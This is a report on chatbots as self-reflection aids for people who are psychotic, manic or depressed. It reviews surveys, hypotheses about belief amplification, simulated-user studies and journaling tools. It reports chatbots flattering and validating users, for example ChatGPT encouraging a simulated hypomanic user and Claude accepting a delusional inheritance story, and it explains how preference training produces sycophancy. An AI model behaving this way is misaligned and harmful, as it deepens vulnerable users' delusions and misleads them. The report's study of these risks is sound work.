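# Chatbots as an aid to self-reflection for people in vulnerable mental states: amplified thinking, dependence and harm

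## Self-reflection, vulnerable mental states and how a chatbot replies

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text they receive. Developers offer them as general assistants for work, study and search. People also write to them about private matters, much as they might in a diary, to record what happened, ask what it meant and find out what they feel. Any tool used this way is a reflection aid, whether it is a notebook, a printed list of prompts or a chatbot.

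Some people who use chatbots for self-reflection are psychotic, manic or depressed at the time. Clinicians and journalists have described users whose psychotic symptoms began or worsened alongside chatbot use. This is popularly called "AI psychosis", but "AI-associated psychosis" is more careful because it describes two things happening together and is not a diagnosis. Another concern is dependence, which means reliance on a chatbot that the person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other support. Studies measure dependence in different ways. Researchers disagree about how much of the harm chatbots cause, how much good they do, and how much an existing illness would explain.

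### What people bring to a chatbot, and how many do it

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University in the United States, asked people what they tell AI that they would not tell anyone else. Many answers concern health, money or sex, but others are plainly reflective. Respondents wrote about a son's death, miscarriages, their state of mind after giving birth and what their dreams might mean. One reported sharing "my innermost fears, confusions and thoughts about who I am."

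*I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer view of such sessions, drawing on 177 Reddit posts and 9,924 comments from ChatGPT's first year. Users typed out disordered thoughts and got back a clear statement of them. They also drafted messages for conversations they dreaded and prepared for therapy sessions. People who post about ChatGPT on a ChatGPT forum are more likely than most to be enthusiasts, so the posts show what people do but are weak evidence of how often they do it.

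Someone who asks a chatbot "Why do I keep procrastinating?" is requesting one explanation of their own behaviour, while "List common reasons for procrastination" requests several and leaves the person to choose among them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorted messages by this distinction. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, more than 90% of the requests about understanding people or judging conduct asked the model for a verdict. The study also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 regular users donated from their own histories. Within each person's messages on personal matters, the odds that a message asked for an interpretation rose by 76% a year. This trend may be steeper than in the general public, because participants qualified for the study by already using chatbots for personal questions. The count also leaves out journaling and self-disclosure that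 contain no request.

How many people use chatbots in this way depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots. One adult in ten, or one chatbot user in five, had turned to one for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults had used one for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five had sought emotional support. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 49% of that age group said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness.

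The Elon survey, from May 2026, puts the figure at 27% of online adults because it counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Half of that group talk through personal problems or feelings with it, or about 13 to 14% of online adults, which is close to Pew's figure. 21% had used a chatbot to explore their identity and self-worth. The Imagining the Digital Future Center also asked about drawbacks, and 35% of the group said the chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, while 15% said it sometimes makes them feel less in touch with reality. The 15% comes from a single checklist item, so it is a reason to look further but doesn't measure psychosis.

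Some estimates are much higher. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of 507 adults surveyed for George Mason University use AI this way. That exceeds the share of people Pew found using chatbots for any purpose, and Pew's sample is ten times larger, so the lower figures are more trustworthy.

Young people and people in distress stand out among those who turn to chatbots for emotional support. A study by the research organisation RAND found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a much lower share in England, nearly 3% of surveyed adolescents, with markedly higher use among vulnerable young people. In *AI-Mediated Mental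 Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who use generative AI, 29.3% had sought emotional support or coping advice from it, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress.

Counting messages instead of people gives a far smaller share. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* cites 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection, which is still more than 47 million messages a day at the volume in its title.

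### Elaboration, integration and rumination

Elaboration means adding detail, links and explanation to an interpretation of one's experience. Suppose a woman's manager walks past her desk one morning without greeting her, and she thinks he is unhappy with her report. By lunchtime she has connected his silence with an email he never answered and a remark he made in March, and has begun to see a pattern that goes back to her last job.

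The next day she asks him. He might say that he had a toothache and hasn't read the report, and she drops the idea. Or he did dislike the report, so she rewrites two pages, and the problem no longer seems bigger than it is. Both outcomes are examples of integration, which means testing an interpretation against the world and other people, then fitting it into ordinary life or letting it go. Psychiatrists call the first step reality testing, or finding out whether a belief or perception matches the world outside one's mind.

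Elaboration can be useful, because without some of it she would have had nothing definite to ask. But it needs only words, so she can do it at her desk in minutes, while integration usually has to wait for an event or someone else's answer.

Rumination is repetitive, passive dwelling on distress and its causes. Someone who is ruminating might lie awake going over the same scene, asking why this always happens to her, and by morning have learned and decided nothing. Useful reflection makes her account of the problem clearer, raises a question that somebody can answer, or ends in a decision to leave the problem alone. The two are hard to tell apart while they are happening because both feel like work on the problem. When two parties keep rehearsing a problem together without moving towards a solution, psychologists call it co-rumination. They first studied it in close friendships, where it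 can make friends feel closer while prolonging the distress.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots could feed rumination, because a model will keep analysing a question that has no answer, such as whether a partner's intentions are good, for as long as the user keeps asking. They did not measure this. Expressive writing, by contrast, has a built-in stopping point, because people write about emotional events for set periods. Researchers have studied it as a treatment since the 1980s, often in randomised trials.

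### Psychosis, mania and depression

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. About 3% of people in the United States experience it at some point in their lives. It is a set of symptoms with many possible causes, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, drugs and severe lack of sleep. Often the first change is in how important things seem. A person may notice her manager's silence, a red car parked outside and a line in a song, and feel that they are connected and about her. An explanation that links them can be a relief. If it hardens into a delusion, a fixed belief that does not give way to contrary evidence, reality testing fails at the last step. She may still ask her manager about it, but she now takes his puzzled denial as a sign that he is part of a plot.

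Mania is a period of raised or irritable mood with high energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas. It is the defining feature of bipolar I disorder, while bipolar II involves depression and a milder form of mania called hypomania. In mania, the pace and scale of a person's ideas become a problem. For example, a woman concludes that her manager kept quiet because he has recognised her as his successor. By midnight she has a plan for the whole company, and by four in the morning she has a second one. Her ideas arrive faster than anyone could check them, and checking feels unnecessary because confidence is itself a symptom. She also goes without the sleep that would normally interrupt the process.

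Depression brings low mood or loss of interest that lasts for weeks, and it biases people toward negative interpretations, both when they form them and when they check them. She takes the silence as confirmation that she is useless. Bad memories come to mind more easily than good ones, so when she looks for evidence she finds what she expected. If the manager praises the report, she thinks he is just being kind. Depressed people also tend to withdraw, so they spend less time with people who might disagree with them. Mania and severe depression can each become psychotic, so one person may show more than one of these patterns within a single episode.

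Ethics boards would be reluctant to let researchers assign people in vulnerable mental states to a chatbot that might make them worse. Many experiments therefore use a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person talking to the chatbot being tested. This is safe and inexpensive, but the model only approximates how, for example, a manic patient would behave.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

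When a person sends a message, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one text. The model calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Each reply therefore depends on the person's earlier messages and the model's own earlier replies. If the last ten messages have treated the manager's hostility as settled, a reply that does the same fits the text well. The model cannot observe the office. Some chatbots can search the web, but if the manager was only irritable because of a toothache, a search would not reveal it.

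Text prediction alone makes a poor assistant, so developers train the model further on human approval. In the standard method, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer builds a reward model, a second program that gives every reply a score, r. The scores are set so that the gap between them matches the raters' choices:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

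The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

This procedure can unintentionally produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of accuracy. For example, a user might accuse a friend of betrayal, and the original model might be equally likely to give either of two replies, one that agrees and one that asks for the friend's side. If raters pick the agreeing reply 60 times in 100, the gap in score is about 0.4. With a penalty weight of 0.2 (an invented but plausible value), a model trained to the mathematical optimum would give the agreeing reply about 88% of the time, turning a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Real training is messier, and developers can instruct raters to mark flattery down. Even then, raters judge a reply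 on the spot and cannot see whether it helped the person a month later.

Users' own ratings have the same limit. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports a warning from researchers on the RAND study that young people may view chatbot advice favourably more because it flatters them than because it is good.

Users' approval can also reward a chatbot for warmth. Relationship-seeking is chatbot behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as claiming to have feelings, disclosing things about itself or appearing invested in the user. It differs from sycophancy because a chatbot can endorse a bad plan in a businesslike tone, and a companion character can profess affection while disagreeing with the user.

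Talking to a model does not by itself retrain it, so each new conversation would start blank if developers did not add a form of memory. They do this by saving notes about the user or searching old conversations, and placing the results in the text that the model continues. A theory about the manager from March can therefore reappear in May as background. Many products let users inspect these notes, delete them or switch the feature off. Some users are drawn to the continuity. The Imagining the Digital Future Center records that one respondent to the Elon survey considers AI a friend because it "has learned me".

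### A diary and a chatbot compared

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) point out in *Watching AI Think* that the writer of a diary is both sender and receiver. A notebook is available at any hour, but any new thought has to come from the writer. A friend can supply new thoughts, but also goes to bed, loses patience, changes the subject and has their own opinions. A chatbot adds content as a friend does, whenever the person wants and for as long as they keep typing. Users value this. One user quoted by Jung and colleagues liked that ChatGPT never gets exhausted or fed up with listening, and others had turned to it because they did not want to burden people who had heard it all before.

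Older aids that do give an answer, such as tarot cards or a tossed coin, leave the interpreting to the person. Someone who feels disappointed when the coin lands on heads has learned what they wanted from their own reaction to a random result. Cheng and colleagues argue that chatbot replies are specific and confident, and that they lean towards what the user already seems to think. Models also rarely ask a clarifying question where a person would, and tend to fill in the missing facts and answer anyway.

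Designers can narrow the difference. Cox and colleagues describe ExploreSelf, which guides reflection with questions generated for each user, and DiaryMate, which uses a language model to help people write introspectively. They note that DiaryMate's users sometimes relied too heavily on the emotional expressions it supplied.

People confide in a chatbot, as in a diary, things they keep from everyone else. One respondent to the Elon survey, who has bipolar II disorder, tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide but hides them from a therapist because they fear being forcibly hospitalized. Unlike a diary, a chatbot can respond, and developers can build it to ask about suicidal intent or give the number of a crisis line. Another respondent, who discusses their history of mental illness in depth with AI, reports that it always checks whether they want to act on their thoughts.

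## The case that chatbots push reflection further than a person can absorb

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial warning that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis, though he had no cases to report. According to Augustin, Pollak and Morrin's *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), he worried that the conversations feel so realistic and that few users understand how the program works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. He had tried ChatGPT himself, and he describes the idea as a "gut feeling" in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

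By 2025 Østergaard was putting most of the blame on sycophancy, because someone developing a delusion is "in need of being guided back to reality". A user mentions a slightly improbable idea, the chatbot supports it, and over many such exchanges the user's thinking drifts away from reality. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he is "quite certain" chatbots cause harm this way, but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. Many users and relatives have written to him with accounts that fit, though a psychiatrist known for this warning will hear mostly from people whose experience matches it. *ChatGPT psychosis* (Dolan, 2025) called his hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient".

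Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design*, looked for a pattern in about fifteen cases from published reports and the media. Use often began with practical tasks and escalated into fixation, and they suggest that sycophancy and the chatbot's memory features strengthened people's conviction. They think the evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than producing schizophrenia from nothing. They also accept that a chatbot may help some vulnerable people cope.

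In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) extended the argument to mania, where he thinks false beliefs matter less than mood and speed. A chatbot could raise a person's elation and self-esteem, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage sexual impulsiveness and keep the person from sleeping. To test this, he opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic. ChatGPT congratulated him, immediately followed every change of subject and asked for his next idea with "Let's light it up." It also named his astrological cryptocurrency company and wrote a pitch for it. He concedes that this was a single conversation and that he may have steered the chatbot's replies. When he dropped the pretence and asked whether it could see the problem, ChatGPT listed the risks accurately, but a manic user is unlikely to ask that question.

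### Beliefs built jointly with a chatbot

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, start from the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis emerges when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can adapt to. They treat long, emotional chatbot sessions as a stressor because these can disturb sleep and replace contact with people who might disagree. They also compare the chatbot with a therapist who, in cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, stays sympathetic while asking questions that loosen a rigid belief and helping the patient test it.

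A man who asks a chatbot every night whether his neighbours are watching him may hear that his fear is understandable. He feels better, but doesn't find out whether they are watching. Clinicians call this habit a safety behaviour, because it relieves the fear and prevents the experience that would disprove it. Hudon and Stip offer their account as a guide for research and make no causal claim.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, Lucy Osler (2025), a philosopher at the University of Exeter, examines where such beliefs take shape. She draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain into notebooks, phones and other people. A long-married couple, for example, may piece together a memory of a holiday that neither could have recalled alone, but they may also become surer of something that never happened. Osler argues that a chatbot stores a person's account of their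 life, as a notebook does, and also replies like someone who shares that life, as a spouse does.

People rely on each other to establish what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise asks their partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot seems to offer the same kind of confirmation, but its only information about the situation is what the user has typed. When Osler presented Claude with a story about a mother hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault, Claude accepted that the inheritance existed and suggested ways to recover the money. The same can happen with the ordinary stories people tell about themselves. A person who describes a break-up selectively can get a chatbot's help developing a story in which they are the wronged partner.

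A less sycophantic chatbot would solve only some of the problem, because this part of the argument does not depend on flattery. Private life leaves few records to check, and much of it is a matter of interpretation. Osler also thinks chatbots' availability matters, since a person has to find a cult or conspiracy group that confirms their beliefs, but already has a chatbot on their phone. Longreads' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis* (2026) quotes an interview in which Osler describes carrying Claude in a pocket, but not "a cult tailored to agree with me". Osler's evidence is a handful of reported cases, which make the process believable but don't show how often it happens.

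### Bidirectional belief amplification

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe the process step by step in *Technological folie à deux* and call it bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics.

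Even before they use a chatbot, people give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and favour reasoning that leads to comfortable conclusions (motivated reasoning). The raters whose choices make a chatbot sycophantic have these biases. Users share them, so they tend to like sycophantic answers.

Suppose a user then writes that a colleague is plotting against her. The model tends to agree, and it adapts its role to the conversation, so its replies can become suspicious too. The reply is also fluent and confident. Confidence is a useful clue to how much a person knows, but a chatbot can sound equally confident when it is wrong. She takes the reply as a well-informed second opinion and becomes surer of the plot. Her next message is more definite, the model builds on it, and the process repeats.

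She may also come to see the chatbot as a companion. People tend to attribute human qualities to things (anthropomorphism), and the chatbot has human mannerisms and habits that encourage attachment. As she trusts it more, she may spend longer with it and see fewer people who could question her belief about the colleague. If the chatbot disagrees, she can object, and models often back down too easily. She can also start a new conversation.

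Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be stronger in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and in socially anxious people, who may prefer a partner that cannot reject them. They describe much of the proposal as speculative, and the evidence on companionship is limited. In one study they cite, people's answers to general knowledge questions shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. A chatbot may therefore be able to change the mind of someone who doesn't consider it a friend.

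Augustin and colleagues think *folie à deux* works as a metaphor but not as a diagnosis. In the classic condition, a dominant partner passes on an already formed delusion, whereas a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. They propose an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot echoes the user's wording, validates what the user says and generates new content from the user's ideas and history. They suspect that validation does the most harm. But a chatbot can elaborate on a user's ideas without praising them. It could express doubt about a theory and still supply five new connections for it.

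Other proposals from 2026 give more weight to the user's state. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, suggest that a chatbot first amplifies an emotion, which then shapes the belief, with anxiety favouring ideas of persecution and elevated mood favouring grandiose ones. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a provisional mechanism that combines the user's vulnerabilities, the pattern of use and the chatbot's traits.

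### What happened in the simulation

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop with simulated users. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played a person with a set level of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Every conversation began with the simulated user saying their team had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. The researchers ran each pairing of user and chatbot ten times, which produced 300 conversations of ten turns each. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

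They then asked whether one side's paranoia predicted the other side's next message, after allowing for how paranoid each side had already been. It did in both directions. Leaving out the other controls, their result can be written as:

user's next rating = a × user's last rating + 0.374 × chatbot's last rating

chatbot's next rating = b × chatbot's last rating + 0.450 × user's last rating

Here a and b are the shares of their own last ratings that the two sides carry over. Even though each side's paranoia raises the other's, paranoia keeps growing in these equations only if (1 − a) × (1 − b) is less than 0.374 × 0.450, or about 0.17. If both sides carry over the same share, that share has to exceed about 59%. Below that, a paranoid remark raises both ratings for a while and then the effect fades. The same coefficients apply when ratings fall, so a calmer reply predicts a calmer user.

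The researchers acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking. They also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so part of the effect came from the instructions. Even without them, two copies of a language model would probably drift towards each other's tone, because language models continue whatever text they receive. The simulation is better evidence about how a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user than about how a person responds to a chatbot.

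### Producing interpretations faster than testing them

The amplification argument is about how strongly a person comes to believe something. The related integration hypothesis holds that a chatbot helps people produce interpretations faster than they can test them. If a person gains six new interpretations a day and tests two, they will have 28 untested ones after a week. A faster or more talkative chatbot adds interpretations but does little to speed up testing, which depends on events and on when other people are free to answer.

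None of the writers above puts the claim in quite these terms. Østergaard comes close when he describes a chatbot keeping pace with racing thoughts, and so do Augustin and colleagues when they point out that a chatbot can generate content indefinitely.

This might happen without psychosis or flattery. In an invented example, a man's wife has left him, saying she couldn't breathe, and late one evening he asks a chatbot what she meant.

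He tells the chatbot what his wife said and that she has left. The chatbot adds that she may have felt controlled. He replies that he likes to plan everything, as his father did, and that his mother used to go quiet at dinner. The chatbot adds that he may have learned as a child to manage people so that they would not withdraw. He then remembers that his wife was quiet on a holiday three years ago, and the chatbot adds that this may have been when she began to leave.

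In his fourth message, he asks only whether the marriage had been ending all that time. The chatbot responds with a three-stage history of the marriage's decline. When he mentions that an earlier girlfriend also left him, it suggests that he may choose partners who are likely to withdraw. At two in the morning, he writes that this explains everything. The chatbot agrees and adds that his friendships may follow the same pattern.

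He gave the chatbot a few facts and memories, and it produced six interpretations and most of the links between them. A counsellor might raise any one of these as a good question and give him a week to think about it. In that week he could ask his wife what she meant, or find out that she was quiet on holiday because she had a migraine. He has had no chance to do either in one evening, and each new interpretation depends on earlier ones he hasn't checked.

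A longer story is also less likely to be true in every part. If each of the six interpretations had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six were right would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The story may still feel more convincing as it grows. Augustin and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

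Everyone has more ideas about their life than they test, and most of those ideas fade harmlessly. For the integration hypothesis to matter, untested interpretations have to last and affect what the person does. A chatbot might make this more likely, because the conversation stays on the screen and can influence later ones. Osler suggests that such a written record can itself seem like proof that someone else agrees.

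### Evidence from before chatbots

Psychologists were studying the search for meaning long before people used chatbots for it. Tong and colleagues cite a model by Philippa Garety and others in which this search can lead to delusions. A person has a strange or frightening feeling, looks for its cause and settles on something outside themselves. Isolation then sustains that explanation by "reducing access to alternative, more normalizing explanations."

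David Sbarra and colleagues' randomised trial, *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation* (2013), assigned 90 recently separated adults to one of three writing tasks. One group wrote about their deepest feelings about the separation, another shaped those feelings into a story, and a control group wrote unemotionally about how they spent their time. The researchers also judged how actively each person was already searching for meaning in the separation.

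People who had been searching hard for an explanation were doing worse up to nine months later if they had written about their feelings, in either form, than if they had done the control task. Within the control group, those searching hardest reported the least distress about the separation. More writing seems to have slowed recovery for people who were already working at an explanation, as the man in the invented example is.

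This finding is the best experimental support for the idea that reflection can go too far, and it emerged without a chatbot or sycophancy, after only a few short sessions. But it comes from a subgroup of a small trial, and nobody tracked whether participants tested their interpretations. The control task may also have helped people by turning their attention to everyday life.

Other research on expressive writing suggests that more elaboration is not always harmful. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* describes a meta-analysis that found no significant long-term effect on depressive symptoms overall, but larger effects with more sessions and more specific topics. The amount of reflection may matter less than who is doing it and whether the task gives it a direction.

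Clinicians also recognise a kind of reflection that is detailed but poorly grounded. Mentalizing means working out what is going on in one's own mind or someone else's. Hudon and Stip note that some people with psychotic disorders do too little of it, while others hypermentalize, attributing excessive or inaccurate meaning and intentions. Peter Fonagy and Anthony Bateman, who developed mentalization-based treatment for borderline personality disorder, describe a related state called pretend mode, in which the patient talks fluently about feelings and motives but the talk is no longer connected to what is actually happening. A therapist trained in this approach tries to interrupt it, because another interpretation would only give the patient more to talk about.

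A chatbot could easily mistake pretend mode for progress, because a person in pretend mode uses rich psychological language that would look insightful in a transcript. When someone is making progress, their account connects with events, but that connection is hard to judge from text alone.

Some therapies for psychosis adjust the depth of reflection to what the patient can manage. In Metacognitive Reflection and Insight Therapy, which the psychologist Paul Lysaker and colleagues developed, the therapist first assesses how well a patient can currently think about their own mind. If a patient can name a feeling but cannot yet see that a belief could be mistaken, the therapist works on the second skill before asking how the belief fits into the patient's life story. The trials of this therapy are small, and pacing is only one of its parts, so they cannot show that pacing itself helps.

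A therapist can slow a patient down without contradicting them. Augustin and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians responding to delusions in a crisis mostly ask what the person believes and how it is affecting them, and less often question whether it is true. A chatbot could ask such questions too, but it usually lacks a fifty-minute limit and the therapist's knowledge of how the patient has been between sessions.

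### Has anyone measured integration?

Existing studies of chatbots and delusions do not directly measure whether reflection outpaces what a person can absorb. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, classified messages in the chat logs of 19 people by whether they endorsed a delusion. Someone who voices a belief may drop it or check it with another person the next day, but the log will not include this unless they tell the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues also describe an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and others, which found that users built on beliefs the chatbot had validated but rarely used the chatbot for reality testing. That comes closer to the question, but people may test their beliefs elsewhere.

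*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots with simulated users, who cannot test an interpretation in everyday life. Augustin and colleagues tabulate eight key works, none of which counts a person's interpretations and tracks what happens to each one. The integration hypothesis is therefore an inference from chatbot behavior, reported cases and older research on people.

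To measure this, researchers would need to track what happens to people's interpretations after the conversation ends. They could recruit a few hundred adults going through something difficult, such as a separation, but with no history of psychosis or mania. They would randomly assign each person to reflect for two weeks in a notebook, with an ordinary chatbot or with a chatbot that could only ask questions. After each session, participants would write down any new explanation they had reached and how sure they were of it. A week later, an interviewer who didn't know their group would ask whether they had checked each explanation with anyone, acted on it, changed it or dropped it.

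If the hypothesis is right, people using the ordinary chatbot would form more explanations than the notebook group without testing many more, and would become surer of the untested ones. If they tested as large a share of their explanations as the notebook group did, that would count against the hypothesis. This is possible, because some of the Reddit users studied by Jung and colleagues used ChatGPT to prepare for conversations they had been dreading, and people may test their explanations in such conversations. The interviews might also prompt people to check their beliefs, so some participants should have only one interview, at the end.

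Such a trial would still leave out the people of most concern, those with psychosis or mania. To study them, researchers would probably have to rely on patients who already use chatbots and agree to share their logs. Clinicians and relatives could then help establish when each belief appeared, who questioned it and whether it changed.

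## The case that guided reflection with a chatbot helps

The man whose wife left him would probably have been awake at two in the morning even without a chatbot, going over the same holiday and the same silence. People who favour guided reflection compare using the chatbot with being alone with those thoughts. They argue that putting experience into words helps many people, and that a good question can help someone who is stuck. Most people in distress have no therapist to ask one.

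Therapists are in short supply. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cites estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in high-income countries. In those countries, only 23% of people with depression get treatment that meets a minimum research standard, compared with 8% in poorer countries. The average wait is more than three months. One woman whom Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* faced a wait of four months or more during a family conflict, and turned to ChatGPT because she "didn't have a person to speak to". She needed support, but the shortage of therapists isn't evidence that chatbots are an effective substitute.

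### What expressive writing achieves

The psychologist James Pennebaker developed the standard expressive writing experiment, in which people write about something upsetting for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four days, while a control group writes about a neutral subject. Nobody replies to what either group writes.

Researchers usually report the effect as d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies found an average benefit across health and psychological outcomes of about 0.15. At that size, about 56% of the writers would do better than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if writing did nothing.

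Frattaroli found larger benefits among people with a health problem or a history of stress, and when people wrote in private for at least 15 minutes at a time. Specific questions or examples of what to write about also helped, which supports the use of prompts. Guo's 2023 meta-analysis of 31 trials with follow-up found a similarly small effect on depression, anxiety and stress, which appeared only some time after people stopped writing. The evidence on depression alone is weaker, since the meta-analysis described earlier in this report found no significant long-term effect. Writing can also set some people back even when the average effect is a small benefit, as it did the separated adults in Sbarra's trial who were already searching hard for an explanation.

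Nobody has settled why writing helps. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreSelf*, list several theories, including the release of suppressed emotion, new insight and a greater sense of control. If part of the benefit comes from finding one's own words, a chatbot that supplies the words could reduce it, while one that only asks questions might preserve it.

### Tools that ask questions

Some people can't get started on a blank page, and others stop because the subject is painful. A printed list of prompts can help them begin, but it can't respond to what they have written. In Song and colleagues' program, ExploreSelf, a user describes a problem and a language model suggests themes. Each theme leads to several questions, and the user decides which to answer. The program can also offer keywords, brief comments on a draft answer and a summary of everything so far. Song and colleagues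 avoided a chat window because a chat keeps people responding to the model's last message, which gives the model too much control over where the reflection goes.

Nineteen South Korean adults used the program for an average of 38 minutes. After a conflict with his children, one man could describe his feelings only as anger or sadness until he saw regret and powerlessness among the keywords. A woman who was often frustrated at missing her own goals chose a question she had never thought to ask, about why she set such standards. Another participant decided that low self-esteem was the root of her problem and moved on to what she could do about it, without examining the cause further.

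After the session, participants believed more strongly that there were ways around their problems. Their average score rose from 22.3 to just under 25 on a scale from 4 to 32. However, the study had no control group. Participants also answered the second questionnaire straight after using the program, so the change may have been brief.

The questions could also mislead people. One man wanted to think about his family, but the model kept asking about his band as though something were wrong with it. He knew nothing was, but he went over it again. A 65-year-old woman felt that the AI sometimes took the lead because it processed information faster than she could form her thoughts. Her remark fits the integration hypothesis, but it describes a single session.

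MindScape, an app from Dartmouth College, bases its questions on the user's recent activity. The phone records sleep, movement, location, screen time and conversation, and GPT-4 turns a summary of this data into an evening journaling prompt. This gives the model some information independent of the user's own account, which is usually all an ordinary chatbot has. In an eight-week study of 20 students, reports of negative emotion fell by 11% and reports of positive emotion rose by 7%. This study also had no control group, and students' moods change over a term for many reasons.

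In *MindfulDiary*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) gave a journaling chatbot to patients whom psychiatrists were treating for major depression. The software tracks whether the conversation is building rapport, exploring the day, dealing with a sensitive topic or ending, and gives the model only the instructions for that stage. Twenty-eight patients aged 12 to 28, half with severe symptoms, completed four weeks and wrote 501 entries in sessions of about seven minutes. The chatbot helped patients whose apathy made it hard to write in detail, and psychiatrists felt that the entries gave them a better understanding of their patients' lives. Kim and colleagues measured symptoms but did not report the results, so the study shows that depressed patients will use such a tool but not whether it makes them less depressed.

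### When the model writes the diary

DiaryMate writes sentences for a user's diary. The user can enter keywords such as "chores, tired, roommate" or ask the model to continue from the existing text. It then offers up to five sentences, which the user can insert, ignore or replace with new ones. In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 24 university students use the tool for ten days.

The students made 932 requests for suggestions and inserted a sentence after fewer than half of them. Those who asked for more suggestions wrote longer entries, but inserting more of them made no clear difference to length. The suggestions may therefore have prompted students to write more of their own, although people who write a lot may just ask for more suggestions. One student was writing about feeding street cats when the model suggested a sentence expressing hope that the cats would live long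 and healthy lives, and she realised she had been thinking the same thing.

Another student began with her own thoughts and feelings, but said that after reading the suggestions, "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said." When a third looked back at the finished diary, it sometimes seemed like someone else's story. Many of the students had studied AI, but some still treated the model's sentences as evidence of what a real person would feel in their situation. One protected herself by putting those sentences in quotation marks.

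As far as anyone knew, the students were not in a vulnerable state, and flattery wasn't needed for the model to influence how they described their feelings. Someone who is depressed and unsure what they feel might be even more inclined to accept a ready-made description. Kim and colleagues suggest having users evaluate each sentence before accepting it, or having the model generate questions instead.

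### Trials against no treatment

Therabot is a generative chatbot that a Dartmouth College team trained on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Participants had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. By eight weeks they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, a large effect.

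The breakup chatbot *overit* addresses a situation closer to that of the man whose wife left. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to either one session of about 20 minutes with the chatbot or a survey alone. The chatbot first asks what happened and looks for a painful belief, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough." It then asks for evidence for and against that belief, suggests other explanations and helps the person say what has changed.

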